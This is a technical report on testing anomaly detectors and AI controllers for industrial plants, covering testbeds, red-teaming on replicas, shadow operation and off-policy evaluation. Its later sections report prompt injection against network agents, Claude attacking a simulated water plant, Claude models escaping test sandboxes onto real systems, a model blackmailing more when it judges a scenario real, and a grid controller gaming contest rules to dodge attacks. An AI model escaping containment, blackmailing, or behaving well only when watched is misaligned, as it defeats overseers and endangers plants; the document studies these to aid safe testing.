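A detector trained on normal days assumes that later normal days will look the same, but in the SWaT data they do not. Wagner, Michels and colleagues (2023), in *TimeSeAD*, compared normal readings from the training and test periods and found clear shifts, for instance in the chemical analyser AIT201. They also found that the data change drastically in the second half of the test period, probably partly because some of the staged attacks seem to have permanently changed the system's behaviour. The labels mark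 those later readings as normal, so a detector that flags the change is penalised for false alarms. Wagner and colleagues concluded that SWaT and WADI, a water-distribution testbed, are unsuitable for evaluating this kind of detector.

WADI has similar problems. *DAICS* (2020) reports that one flow meter stayed between 0 and 2.3 cubic metres an hour in the training data but reached 3.3 in the test data. Any detector that had learned the lower range could flag the higher flow even without an attack.

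Researchers often deal with shifts in a sensor's baseline by removing the sensor. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) leaves out SWaT's chemical analysers because their baselines moved by up to 18 standard deviations between recordings. It also drops the first six hours of start-up and fills gaps in WADI's communications by linear interpolation. These steps make sense for comparing algorithms, but they remove the effects of drift, start-up and lost messages, which are among the main reasons for using real equipment. A plant that removed its chemical analysers from monitoring could also miss an attack on its dosing.

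The choice of sensors can also change the score substantially. In tests by Sarfraz and colleagues, PCA scored 0.50 with all 127 WADI channels and 0.66 on a 112-channel version that some papers use. The 112-channel version also has far fewer readings labeled as attacks, so the two are different tests, although papers have compared results across such versions as if they were the same.

### Moving a detector to another site

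An operator mainly wants to know how much of a good result on SWaT would carry over to another plant. The direct test is to train a detector at one site and run it unchanged at another. There is little published evidence of this kind, and the data for it are scarce. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) identified 83 datasets for industrial security research, of which only 15.7% came from systems in operation.

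*Medoid Prototype Alignment for Cross-Plant Unknown Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Wang, 2026) tested attack detectors moved between a natural-gas system and a water-storage system. The method adapts a detector by matching typical examples from the old site with typical examples from the new one. The average F1 score was 0.838 across four tasks with unfamiliar attacks, and results clearly depended on the direction of the move. This score was measured after adaptation, so it does not show how much performance would have dropped without it.

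Two other studies from 2026 refitted the same methods to each process. This is an easier test than moving a trained detector to a new process, but performance still dropped sharply.

Hartung and colleagues tested 30 methods on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and on a real distillation plant running three processes. The average F1 score fell from 0.859 on the simulator to 0.532 on the plant, where no method exceeded 0.718. The average area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises results over all thresholds, fell from 0.906 to 0.361.

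Simulated faults usually begin as sudden steps, while those on the plant developed gradually and the plant's controllers partly hid them. If a pipe slowly clogs, for example, a controller may open a valve further to keep the flow constant. The flow reading then stays normal, and only the valve's position shows the fault.

Part of the drop comes from the simulator being too easy. Hartung and colleagues cite an untrained neural network that scored above 0.93 on it. The plant figures may also overstate the detectors' performance, because anomalies made up 25% to 41% of the plant's test readings. Precision would be lower at a working plant where faults are rare.

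*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors on the same simulator and on a liquid-sodium test loop with 143 channels. Blakely altered recorded data from both in the same ways and let each detector flag 0.1% of normal readings, which is about three false alarms a day for a detector that decides every 30 seconds. The table gives the share of altered readings that the best detector in each family flagged.

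| Alteration | Classical, simulator | Classical, sodium loop | Neural, simulator | Neural, sodium loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Detectors that ranked higher on the simulator also tended to rank higher on the loop. The rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 would mean an identical order, although Blakely does not claim that the association is statistically significant. A simulator may therefore help an operator shortlist detectors, but its detection rates are a poor forecast for the plant. The two processes also differ in many ways besides one being simulated, so it is impossible to tell from this study how much of the loss comes from simulation.

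The two studies differ on whether deep-learning or classical methods perform better. On the distillation plant, the best deep-learning method averaged 0.624 and the best classical one 0.562, while on the sodium loop the neural detectors did worst. Hartung and colleagues tuned each method for up to 24 hours and used faults that developed in the real process. Blakely used one fixed configuration per detector and changed the data after recording, so no controller reacted to the changes. Blakely's detectors were also trained on data from the same period as the test data, which could affect the two types of method differently. I would not choose between them based on either study without repeating the comparison on data from the plant in question.

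Better data are starting to appear. *NoBOOM*, a collection published in 2025, includes labelled recordings from a running process at the chemical company BASF.

### What a testbed leaves out

Scale affects how fast a process changes. The distillation plant can produce 5 tonnes a year, or about 0.6 kilograms an hour. A vessel ten times larger in each dimension holds 1,000 times as much but has only 100 times the surface, so it heats and cools roughly ten times more slowly. A detector that looks for changes over ten minutes on the small plant might need well over an hour of data on the large one, so staff would get its warnings later.

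Most testbed recordings are also too short to show ageing. The distillation plant supplied about 520 hours of steady operation with water and 30 hours with its most complex mixture, while control equipment often stays in service for a decade or more. Over that time valves begin to stick, deposits build up in pipes and sensors drift. Testers can fit a worn valve or block a pipe, but they have to know which faults to imitate and how they combine.

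Testbed recordings lack seasonal variation for the same reason. SWaT's standard recording covers about 11 days and WADI's covers 16. A waterworks that draws from a river faces spring floods, warm water in summer and changes in demand over the year. A detector trained on any two weeks of data could mistake normal conditions in the next season for an attack.

The easiest of these gaps to narrow is the difference between the laboratory's configuration and the operator's. Like the Texas solar plants, two sites with identical equipment may run different software, so a test on a laboratory's standard settings would not be a reliable guide to either site. Operators can put a spare controller on a hardware-in-the-loop rig, load it with the site's current software and settings, and repeat the tests whenever either changes.

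## Red-teaming on replicas

Most of the tests described so far are meant to reproduce the conditions a component is likely to meet. In red-teaming, engineers try to make the component fail or misbehave. One success proves that a weakness exists. But 300 unsuccessful attempts do not support a claim that the probability of failure in service is below 1 in 100, because the testers did not choose the attempts to match the mix of real demands. An operator has to use other methods to estimate how often failures will occur.

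### What red teams try

False sensor data is the most direct way to mislead a component that controls a process. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes such tests for a learned agent that recommends ways to relieve overloaded power lines. The tests alter the measurements the agent receives but not the simulated grid itself, so any harm comes from the agent's decisions. One program imitates ordinary faults, such as a reading that drops to zero or strays from the true value, typically for about half an hour. Two others imitate an intruder who keeps each change too small for the operator's usual checks to catch. One of these two learns when a change will do the most damage.

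Tjhay and colleagues measure how often the false data changes the agent's recommendation, how long the grid survives, how far performance falls and how long it takes to recover. Recovery time matters because an agent that errs for five minutes is much less dangerous than one that errs for the rest of the day.

Red teams should also test defences, both by trying to defeat them and by timing them. Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* that generative models can now forge readings consistent enough with the physics to pass standard anomaly detectors. Some forgery checks are also too slow. One that needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal cannot protect a relay that works on a 4-millisecond cycle.

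Poisoned training data corrupts a component before it reaches the plant. Suppose a leak detector covers 100 pumping stations, and someone has labelled every past leak at one of them as normal. The detector may learn to ignore leaks at that station, but if leaks are spread evenly, its overall detection rate falls by only one percentage point. Testers can add known false records to a copy of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the data checks catch those records. They then need to examine the model's results station by station. Tjhay and colleagues leave this kind of attack out of their tests, partly because they assume that operators keep their models in secure IT systems. That assumption is weaker when a vendor trains the model. The EU's AI Act requires measures against manipulation of training data, but Tjhay and colleagues point out that it does not explain how to assess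 robustness.

Language models may also mistake text they were only meant to read, such as a line in a maintenance ticket or an equipment log, for an instruction. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tested three language models as agents running communication networks, in 130 scenarios. An agent without defences was highly vulnerable. Warnings in the prompt and a second model acting as judge both helped, but some unsafe actions still got through. In a further test, a gate outside the model compared each action with trusted records of what staff had authorised. It blocked the tampered requests and let valid changes through.

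Such a gate is only as reliable as its records. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) notes that earlier studies of AI agents on power grids had not corrupted the evidence that an agent and its gate both use. If both receive a false pressure reading, they may agree on the wrong action. The paper also cites NRT-Bench, in which testers pressured teams of language models over several rounds of messages until the teams lost critical safety functions in a simulated nuclear control room.

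*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) recommends testing agents against rare events, degraded sensors and failures of the software tools they depend on, none of which requires an intruder. A frozen water intake on the same night as a network outage may be more likely than a skilled attack and may disrupt the component just as badly.

### Deciding what to try on the real plant

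Security testers already have methods for deciding which tests are safe to run on operational technology (OT). One of the most detailed comes from Lancaster University. *Risk-Based Safety Scoping of Adversary-Centric Security Testing on Operational Technology* (Staves, Gouglidis et al., 2024) combines established safety analysis with measurements of how testing tools affect equipment.

The testers first choose which levels of the plant to examine. For each device in scope, they ask what would happen if something such as flow, pressure or communication were missing, too high, too low or late. They then work backwards from each hazard to the events that could cause it, and use a testbed to measure how likely each tool is to trigger those events. The results determine where the test takes place and its rules, such as how closely staff supervise and whether testers may send commands or only observe.

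| Setting | Risk to the plant | Accuracy of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Live plant | High | High |
| Separate test environment | Medium | Medium |
| Physical testbed | Low | Medium to low |
| Digital twin | Low | Low |
| Review of documents | None | Very low |

Staves and colleagues demonstrated the method on a water tank with a real controller and a real operator's panel, but a simulated tank and pump. The tank overflows if the pump is running with the water already high, and a testing tool also cuts off control. They identified five ways in which a tool could do that. If these events are independent, the chance of an overflow is at most:

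P(overflow) ≤ P(E₁) × [P(E₂) + P(E₃) + P(E₄) + P(E₅) + P(E₆)]

E₁ is the pump running with high water, and E₂ to E₆ are the five ways to lose control. If E₁ holds for 5% of the test and each of the others has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the risk is at most 1 in 4,000. Staff can reduce it to almost zero by locking the pump off during the test.

The measurements showed why testers should try their tools on a replica first. The controller began to respond more slowly at about 400 small messages a second. The panel showed no delay until it suddenly lost nearly all messages at 1,000 a second. Three widely used scanning tools stopped the controller, and restoring it took a power cycle and a full reset. A change to the controller's program solved the problem for two of the tools, but the researchers found no fix for the third and concluded that testers should not use it on that controller. The panel, which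 had better hardware, withstood all three.

Some of the calculated probabilities are less secure. Staves and colleagues estimated a 1 in 3 million chance that the panel would respond too slowly, based on 15 minutes of data at 400 messages a second, or about 360,000 messages. Even if they had measured every message, and all were independent and on time, the data would support an upper limit of only about 1 in 120,000. The lower estimate depends on the curve they fitted to the data, and they chose the threshold for "too slow" arbitrarily.

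They evaluated the method by interviewing five people from industry and did not try it on a live plant. They justified the small number with a model from usability research, in which five people who each have a 31% chance of spotting a given problem together find about 85% of the problems. Five interviews may be enough to find confusing steps, but they cannot show that the method prevents accidents. The interviewees mostly liked the method, though some expected operators to refuse live tests even at low risk. Others had no testbed and could test only on the live plant.

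The method covers harm that testing tools cause by accident, but a red team that tries to mislead an AI component intends to produce a harmful command. If the component controls the pump, false readings could make it start the pump just when the water is high, so the events in the formula are no longer independent. These tests belong on a replica unless engineers have disconnected the component's outputs from the equipment. The accuracy column may also need adjusting for AI components, because a digital twin of the operator's own plant could reveal more about a component's decisions than a testbed built to resemble a different plant.

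### An opponent that disconnects power lines

Software can search a replica for failures far faster than people can. One of the longest-running examples is Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that began in 2019. Competitors submit a program that has to keep a simulated grid running, usually for a week in five-minute steps. The program can switch lines on or off, rearrange connections inside substations and change the output of power plants. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 300 people took part in one of the 2020 contests.

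*Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) describes a track of that contest with an automated opponent. Once a day, at a random time, the opponent disconnected one of ten lines for four hours. It was more likely to choose a line carrying more than its usual load. The three researchers, from the French grid operator RTE, ran several controllers with and without the opponent. On their scale, doing nothing scores 0, completing a scenario scores 80, and reducing costs adds up to 20 more points.

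| Controller | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|
| First place, contest with opponent | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| Second place, contest with opponent | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| Third place, contest with opponent | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| A top entry from an earlier contest without opponent | 58.21 | 19.10 |
| Simple baseline that reconnects lines | 25.75 | 10.76 |

The entry from the earlier contest lost two-thirds of its score, and an operator who had tested it only in ordinary conditions would have had no warning. Omnes and colleagues suggest that practice against the opponent made the other three more robust, but they had only one strong controller from the earlier contest for comparison. Those three also did better without the opponent, so they may simply have been better controllers.

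The contest score also didn't show how the controllers survived. Omnes and colleagues checked at every step whether losing any of the ten lines would overload another. On this check, the winner was clearly better prepared than the rest, while the runners-up did about as well as the simple baseline. The runners-up had probably done well in the contest by recovering after a line was lost. Recovery may be good enough in a simulator that gives controllers five minutes to respond, but it is a poor substitute for preparation when protection equipment acts within a fraction of a second.

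Designing a good opponent is difficult. The organisers of the 2021 contest wanted theirs to be unpredictable and equally aggressive towards every competitor, while keeping the contest realistic (*Learning to run a power network with trust*, 2021). Another group replaced the fixed-rule opponent with one that learned which disconnections did the most harm. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that this opponent exposed weaknesses in earlier winning controllers, and that training against it made controllers more robust.

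Scores have since risen. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, report a learned controller that lasted an average of 98.43% of a four-week scenario, compared with 10.5% for a baseline that took no action. The test grid had only 14 substations, whereas real transmission networks have thousands of nodes.

The 2026 contest showed how a controller can do well by avoiding the attacks meant to test it. The grid had three regions and 22 lines that the opponent could attack. The rules cancelled an attack if any attackable line in the target region was already out of service. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that used this rule by deliberately keeping one such line disconnected in each region when it estimated that the grid could spare it. In 764 practice scenarios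 of up to a week each, the controller faced 62 attacks, compared with 2,378 when the researchers switched off the deliberate disconnections.

They disclose the trick and say that these figures measure exposure to attack rather than the ability to withstand one. A real attacker could choose a different line and exploit the controller's reduced spare capacity. The version without the trick is better evidence of robustness. It completed 679 of the 764 scenarios (89%) while facing about three attacks in each. The full controller completed 706, and 189 of 208 in the contest's final test.

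The researchers designed this trick by hand, but a learned controller could discover the same loophole in training without anyone noticing. Testers should therefore count the attacks that took place in each run, because a run with no attacks doesn't show that the controller can survive one.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Almost any system will fail in a sufficiently hostile simulation. A car, for example, cannot avoid every driver who swerves into its lane at the last moment. Engineers learn more from the failures most likely to happen in practice, and adaptive stress testing searches for those. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

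The search program controls the chance events in a simulated encounter, such as when a pilot turns or changes height. It does not need to know how the collision-avoidance system works inside, so testers could use it on a neural network too. After each simulated encounter it calculates a score:

score = Σ log p(xₜ) + B, if the aircraft nearly collide

score = Σ log p(xₜ) − d, if they do not

Here p(xₜ) is the probability of the chance event at step t, B is a bonus and d is the closest distance between the aircraft. The distance term guides the search towards a near collision. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so of two encounters that end in a near collision, the more likely one scores higher. The program uses reinforcement learning to concentrate on the most promising sequences.

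Lee and colleagues defined a near collision as two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Their searches found a near collision in 18 of 100 runs with two aircraft and 25 of 100 with three. Random sampling with the same computing time found none in two-aircraft encounters.

The aircraft started in positions likely to lead to a near collision and the search then steered them towards one, so these percentages are not failure rates. In a separate study of about six million simulated encounters, ACAS X had a near collision in 1.7 of every 10,000, compared with 2.2 for TCAS, the system it was designed to replace.

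The most useful results were the individual cases. In some three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. The system told all three pilots to hold the same rate of climb, so the aircraft kept closing in without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew this could happen and were working on it. Other cases depended on such violent manoeuvres that Lee and colleagues judged them even rarer than their model implied. Someone who knows how pilots fly has to separate the plausible failures from these unlikely ones.

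They also searched for encounters in which only one of the two systems failed. From 2,700 starting situations for each case, they found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. After retraining a model, operators could use the same technique to look for situations that the old version handled safely and the new one does not.

Errors in the simulator carry over into the search results. In these experiments the sensors had no noise, and every pilot obeyed the first instruction after exactly five seconds. When a search found nothing, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the program had missed it. Even so, their results formed part of the certification case for ACAS X, which the US standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018. Researchers have since applied the method to self-driving cars, and *Importance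 Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cites it alongside newer search techniques.

### Claude as the attacker on a simulated water plant

In the summer of 2025, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to attack a simulated water-treatment plant. The exercise tested the plant's defences, so it provides no evidence about whether an AI component could run a water plant safely.

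PNNL operates the simulated plant for CISA. Its researchers wanted to speed up adversary emulation, in which defenders reproduce a known attack or the habits of a known group of attackers to find out what their defences miss. They built software that let Claude turn a written request into a sequence of actions on the plant's network, using tools they had prepared. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports PNNL's estimate that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks.

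That figure is PNNL's own estimate and does not come from a timed comparison with human experts. Anthropic's account omits the number of runs, the share that succeeded and the weaknesses they exposed. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. The exercise used Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have overtaken, so both attackers and defenders can probably do more now.

During one run, a prepared tool failed, and Claude switched to a different known technique that achieved the same goal. This ability to improvise makes the attacker realistic, but it undermines methods like that of Staves and colleagues, in which testers measure each tool's effect on the equipment before approving it. The attacker may use a technique nobody has measured, and on a live controller like the one in Lancaster, a single unsuitable scan could stop the process. Operators should keep such an attacker on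 a replica unless something outside the model limits it to approved actions.

### Faster attacks and short test windows

Speeding up an attack shortens the whole round of testing and repair by much less, because people still have to fix the flaws it exposes. Suppose it takes three weeks to reconstruct an attack and two weeks to design, approve and install a fix. One round takes five weeks and nearly fills a 38-day refuelling outage. If the reconstruction takes three hours, which is 168 times faster, a round still takes just over two weeks, so the outage has room for only two rounds instead of one.

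The larger benefit is that a team can attack the replica for months before the window opens, fix the weaknesses and repeat the attacks to check the fixes. It can then reserve the window for tests that require the real plant, such as checking whether the installed software and alarm limits match those on the replica. This matters most where windows are rare. Interviewees told Staves and colleagues that some sites stop for maintenance only every five to ten years.

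When a vendor updates an AI component, testers can also repeat a stored set of attacks to check quickly whether an old weakness has returned, though this will not prove the new version safe. Testers need to keep adding new attacks, or developers may train the component to resist only the ones in the set.

### Replicas that are not isolated

Red-teaming on a replica assumes that the attack stays inside it. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that the environment was a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real.

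A replica of a plant may be connected to outside systems in several ways. A digital twin receives live data, a vendor may have remote access for support, and engineers may use the same laptop on both the replica and the plant. If an attack crossed one of these links, the red team could cause the accident it was trying to prevent. The results would also be unreliable, because some responses would have come from equipment outside the replica.

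Telling a model that it is in a simulation does nothing to contain it, and may give it a reason to dismiss signs that it has left the simulation. Engineers should block outgoing connections by default and use equipment that physically allows data to flow only into the replica. Before the attacker starts, they can send harmless messages from inside the replica to confirm that none get out. They should also set the test to stop automatically if any traffic leaves.

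### Models that recognise a test

A language model that recognises a replica may behave better there than it would on the live plant. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 controlled email at a fictional company and could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The researchers asked it to consider first whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested.

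The researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so something else about those runs may have affected both its conclusion and its behaviour. The scenario was also far removed from plant operation. But if a model recognised a replica in 90% of runs and its behaviour differed as much as it did in those runs, testers would see misconduct in about 11% of runs, compared with 55% on the real plant.

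Testers can make it harder for the model to recognise a replica by using recorded plant data, realistic equipment names and long stretches of routine work between attacks. They can also compare the model's routine behaviour on the replica and at the plant, such as how often it asks an operator for confirmation. If it asks before 40% of its actions on the replica but only 10% at the plant, its good behaviour on the replica is weak evidence of how it will behave at the plant.

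## Recorded data and shadow operation

A model that receives the plant's own measurements has fewer clues that it is being tested than one running on a replica. Operators can supply these measurements safely through replay, which feeds the component records of past operation, or through shadow operation, which feeds it live data. In both, the operator logs the component's outputs without carrying them out, so nobody sees what effect they would have had on the plant.

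### Replaying plant records

Testers choose a period excluded from the component's training data, feed the component the measurements from that period in their original order, and compare its outputs with what happened next. A computer can often process a year of records in hours, and testers can repeat the run for every retrained version.

A replay can easily give the component information that it would not have had at the time. Suppose a solar forecaster uses satellite images that take 15 minutes to arrive. If the replay supplies the noon image at noon, the forecaster gets it 15 minutes early and its score will be too good. Weather archives create a similar risk because they hold both the forecasts issued on the day and analyses that meteorologists calculated later from observations. In the Bluebird twin, Pepper and colleagues take the hidden "true" wind for past flights from the later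 analysis.

Data from plant historians can also mislead testers. Many historians save space by storing a new value only when a reading has changed by more than a set amount, which removes much of the noise. A detector that does well on such records may raise far more alarms on the raw signal.

Reusing the same records also inflates scores. When developers keep the version that scored best on a given year's records, they partly select for luck, so testers should hold back records from a final period that no developer has used.

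### Shadow operation behind a one-way link

In shadow operation, the component has to answer before anyone knows the outcome. It also has to work in real time, with messages arriving late or going missing as they will in service. In an interview in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS said that the team had to limit how far ahead one Bluebird agent planned so that it could respond in real time during its college exam. The agent then sometimes struggled with long-term planning. A replay that paused for each answer would not have revealed this problem.

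The component must not be able to reach the control network. A firewall can enforce this with software rules, but these can be misconfigured. A data diode enforces it physically, typically with an optical fibre that has a transmitter at the plant end and only a receiver at the other. The receiver cannot request lost messages, so the sender numbers its messages and often sends extra copies, and testers log any gaps. The data should come from a historian or a passive copy of network traffic, because software that queried the controllers directly could overload them, as the scanning tools did.

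A one-way link leaves the command path untested. When the operator later gives the component control, engineers have to add a connection that can send commands to the equipment, with its own permissions, delays and faults. They can test that connection on a hardware-in-the-loop rig first.

Components with a memory need extra care. If one orders a valve to close and the next reading shows it open, the component may treat the valve as stuck and raise an alarm or order more drastic action. A language model might instead infer that it is in a test. Testers can reduce the confusion by telling the component after each step what the operator actually did, but it then no longer works exactly as it would when controlling the system.

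### Forecasts, alarms and base rates

A solar forecast does not affect how much the sun shines, so testers can score it in shadow operation much as they would in service. The same is usually true of alarms, because a bearing wears out whether or not a shadow detector raises one. Maintenance is an exception. If a model predicts that a generator will fail within 30 days and staff happen to replace the worn part in the second week, testers cannot tell whether the prediction was right.

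Real data also contain faults at their real frequency, or base rate, which makes a large difference to how useful an alarm is. Suppose a detector catches 99% of faults, gives a false alarm in 1% of checks without a fault, and looks for a fault that is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. In 100,000 checks it would produce these results on average:

| | Fault present | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
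| Alarm | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are right, or about 9%. In general, if s is the share of faults the detector catches, f is its false-alarm rate and b is the base rate:

share of alarms that are right = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Catching every fault would still leave the share of alarms that are real at about 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%. Requiring two alarms in a row instead would raise it to about 91%, if errors at successive checks were independent and each fault lasted for both checks. But a badly calibrated sensor could cause false alarms at every check, so operators should measure the benefit on their own data.

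The same detector would look excellent on many test sets. In Hartung and colleagues' study, at least 25% of the test readings from the distillation plant were anomalies. At that base rate, 97% of the detector's alarms would be right.

Shadow operation measures false alarms much better than missed faults. With one check an hour, a three-month trial would give about 2,190 checks, with about 22 false alarms and only two faults. If faults occur independently, there is an 11% chance that the trial would include none. Testers can roughly estimate the false-alarm rate from such a trial, but they need older records or faults staged on a testbed to estimate the share of faults caught.

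### What a controller's shadow record leaves out

A controller in shadow operation runs in open loop, so its recommendations don't affect the plant. Suppose it recommends an inflow to a tank that is 2 litres a minute higher than the operator's setting. The operator's setting keeps the level steady, so the log shows a small difference that looks harmless. If the controller had been in charge, the tank would have gained 120 litres in the first hour. A good controller would then respond to the rise by reducing the inflow, while a bad one might let the tank overflow. The two can't be told apart from the shadow record because the level never rises.

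A high rate of agreement with the operator doesn't show that a component works well. If operators leave a valve alone in 98% of checks, a program that never recommends anything will agree with them 98% of the time. Testers should at least score separately the 2% of checks in which operators act. Even in those checks, the component may disagree because it found something better, or may agree with an operator who is wrong.

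Some faults show up even when no one carries out the commands. Testers can count late answers, commands outside permitted limits and recommendations that flip back and forth. They can also ask experts to review the recommendations. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) describe asking grid operators whether they would carry out proposed switching plans and, if not, why. The researchers turned the answers into constraints for the software.

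Reasons are more useful than a plain yes or no. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had air traffic controllers watch the Bluebird agents Hawk and Falcon in simulated exercises. The display marked which other aircraft each agent considered relevant to a decision. In one case Hawk was cautious because an aircraft was catching up with a slower one, and the controllers objected that it was gaining at only 12 knots. At that speed it would take 25 minutes to gain 5 nautical miles. A log of Hawk's instructions alone would not have shown why it was cautious. The controllers often judged that both agents fell short of good practice.

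Shadow data also come from people who are working without the component and may work differently with it. *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) reports observations from two UK operations rooms, where controllers adapt to whoever is beside them, taking more shortcuts with a familiar, experienced colleague and more care with a new one. Recordings of human teams are therefore a weak guide to how a controller would work with an AI agent.

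### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate a new controller's results from records made under the old one. It gives more weight to records in which the old controller happened to act as the new one would. Let π_old(a|s) be the probability that the old controller takes action a in situation s, and π_new(a|s) the same for the new controller. The weight of a record is the product of their ratios over all its steps:

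w = Π π_new(aₜ|sₜ) / π_old(aₜ|sₜ)

With n records, where R is the result of each (for instance, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise), the estimate is:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × Rᵢ

This is the likelihood ratio from importance sampling, applied to actions instead of operating conditions. Its main advantage is that testers do not need a simulator. The probability of a record also depends on how the plant responds to each action, but those response probabilities are the same under both controllers and cancel out of the ratio.

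The weights become unmanageable when the controllers differ greatly. Suppose a controller can open or close a valve at each of ten steps, and the old controller opens it 10% of the time and the new one 90%. Each opening multiplies the weight by nine and each closing divides it by nine, so a record with ten openings gets a weight of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

| Openings in ten steps | Share of old controller's records | Weight | Share of new controller's runs |
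|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 1/43 million | 1 in 111 million |
| 5 | 0.15% | 1 | 0.15% |
| 9 | 1 in 111 million | 43 million | 39% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 3.5 billion | 35% |

An operator with 10,000 records would almost certainly have none with nine or ten openings, although the new controller would produce such runs about three-quarters of the time. The estimated failure probability would then usually be close to zero, however dangerous the new controller was. If the records did include one run with ten openings, and it ended in failure, the estimate would jump to about 350,000, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, but the estimate would then depend almost entirely on that one run.

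Off-policy evaluation works better for small changes and short sequences. If the new controller is 1.1 times as likely to take the recorded action at each step, the weight is only 2.6 after ten steps, but it reaches about 9,400 over the 96 quarter-hours of a day. I would therefore use it to compare a slightly retrained controller with its predecessor over short periods, but would not rely on it to approve a new kind of controller.

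Testers can't assess actions that never occur in the records. If operators have always kept a line at or below 415 kilovolts, no weighting can show what happens at 419 kilovolts. The formula leaves out the part of the new controller's behaviour that has no match in the records, without raising an error. Testers can check for this by averaging the weights, which should come to about 1 with enough records. If the new controller takes an unrecorded action in 20% of one-step decisions, the average will be about 0.8.

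This limit is severe in plants because many conventional controllers always respond to a given situation in the same way, so their records contain no alternatives. Human operators vary more, but nobody logs how likely they were to choose each action, so testers have to estimate it. Operators also act on things that sensors miss. If they open a bypass valve whenever they hear a pump rattle, the records will link the open valve with pump failures, and an analyst who doesn't know about the noise may blame the valve.

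Operators can make future records more informative by randomly varying an action within limits known to be safe and logging the probability of each choice. However, this requires permission to experiment on the running plant and yields no evidence about actions outside those limits.

### Three projects with live or recorded data

Of three well-documented projects, only Project Bluebird planned a true shadow trial of a controller, and as of early December 2026 there was no public report that the trial had run. The other two gave advice that staff could act on.

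| Project | Duration | Compared with | Could staff act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar forecasting in Britain | 3 years 9 months, including research | Existing forecasts | Yes, once it reached the control room |
| GridOptions in the Netherlands | Not given | No switching, and operators' usual plans | Yes |
| Bluebird live trial | Planned for 2026 | Controllers on duty | No |

The solar forecast came from Open Climate Fix, a British non-profit, and the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances Britain's electricity supply and demand. According to NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026), the project began in September 2021 with a replay test of models trained on 2020 data and scored on 2021 data. For national forecasts up to two hours ahead, the best model had an average error of 233 megawatts (MW), compared with 650 MW for NESO's own forecast. A later model reduced the error to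 190 MW on the same year's data. The team had run thousands of experiments, so some of the gain may come from choosing models that happened to suit 2021, but luck is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

The project then moved to a live service that control-room engineers could consult. According to the Energy Networks Association's project page, its forecasts were about 40% more accurate than two existing ones for up to eight hours ahead. The gain was smaller than in the first test, but the forecasts looked further ahead and the comparison was different. The service was available more than 99.5% of the time, which would allow almost 44 hours of outages a year.

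A test on 2021 data would not have shown some of the problems the team met. Small parts of the code broke in a leap year. One bug gave different results on a local machine with several processors than on a cloud machine with one, so a good score on the local machine would not have applied to the cloud machine. Even the "true" solar output was an estimate, and the regional estimates did not add up to the national one.

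By November 2025, NESO was using the forecast to help decide how much reserve capacity to buy, according to pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025). Open Climate Fix says the forecast has halved errors and saves at least £30 million a year. Outsiders with the data could check the error reduction against recorded generation. The saving is harder to verify because it depends on how much reserve capacity NESO would have bought without the forecast.

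GridOptions suggests ways for operators at TenneT, the Dutch transmission company, to relieve overloaded lines by changing connections inside substations. It relies mainly on search and optimisation, which machine learning might speed up. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, which covered nine substations. Each evening, it calculated how a set of switching plans would perform under the next day's forecast supply and demand, and operators chose whether to use one. Calculating new plans every day would have taken too long and overwhelmed the operators, so the first deployment used a fixed shortlist that the team could update about once a month.

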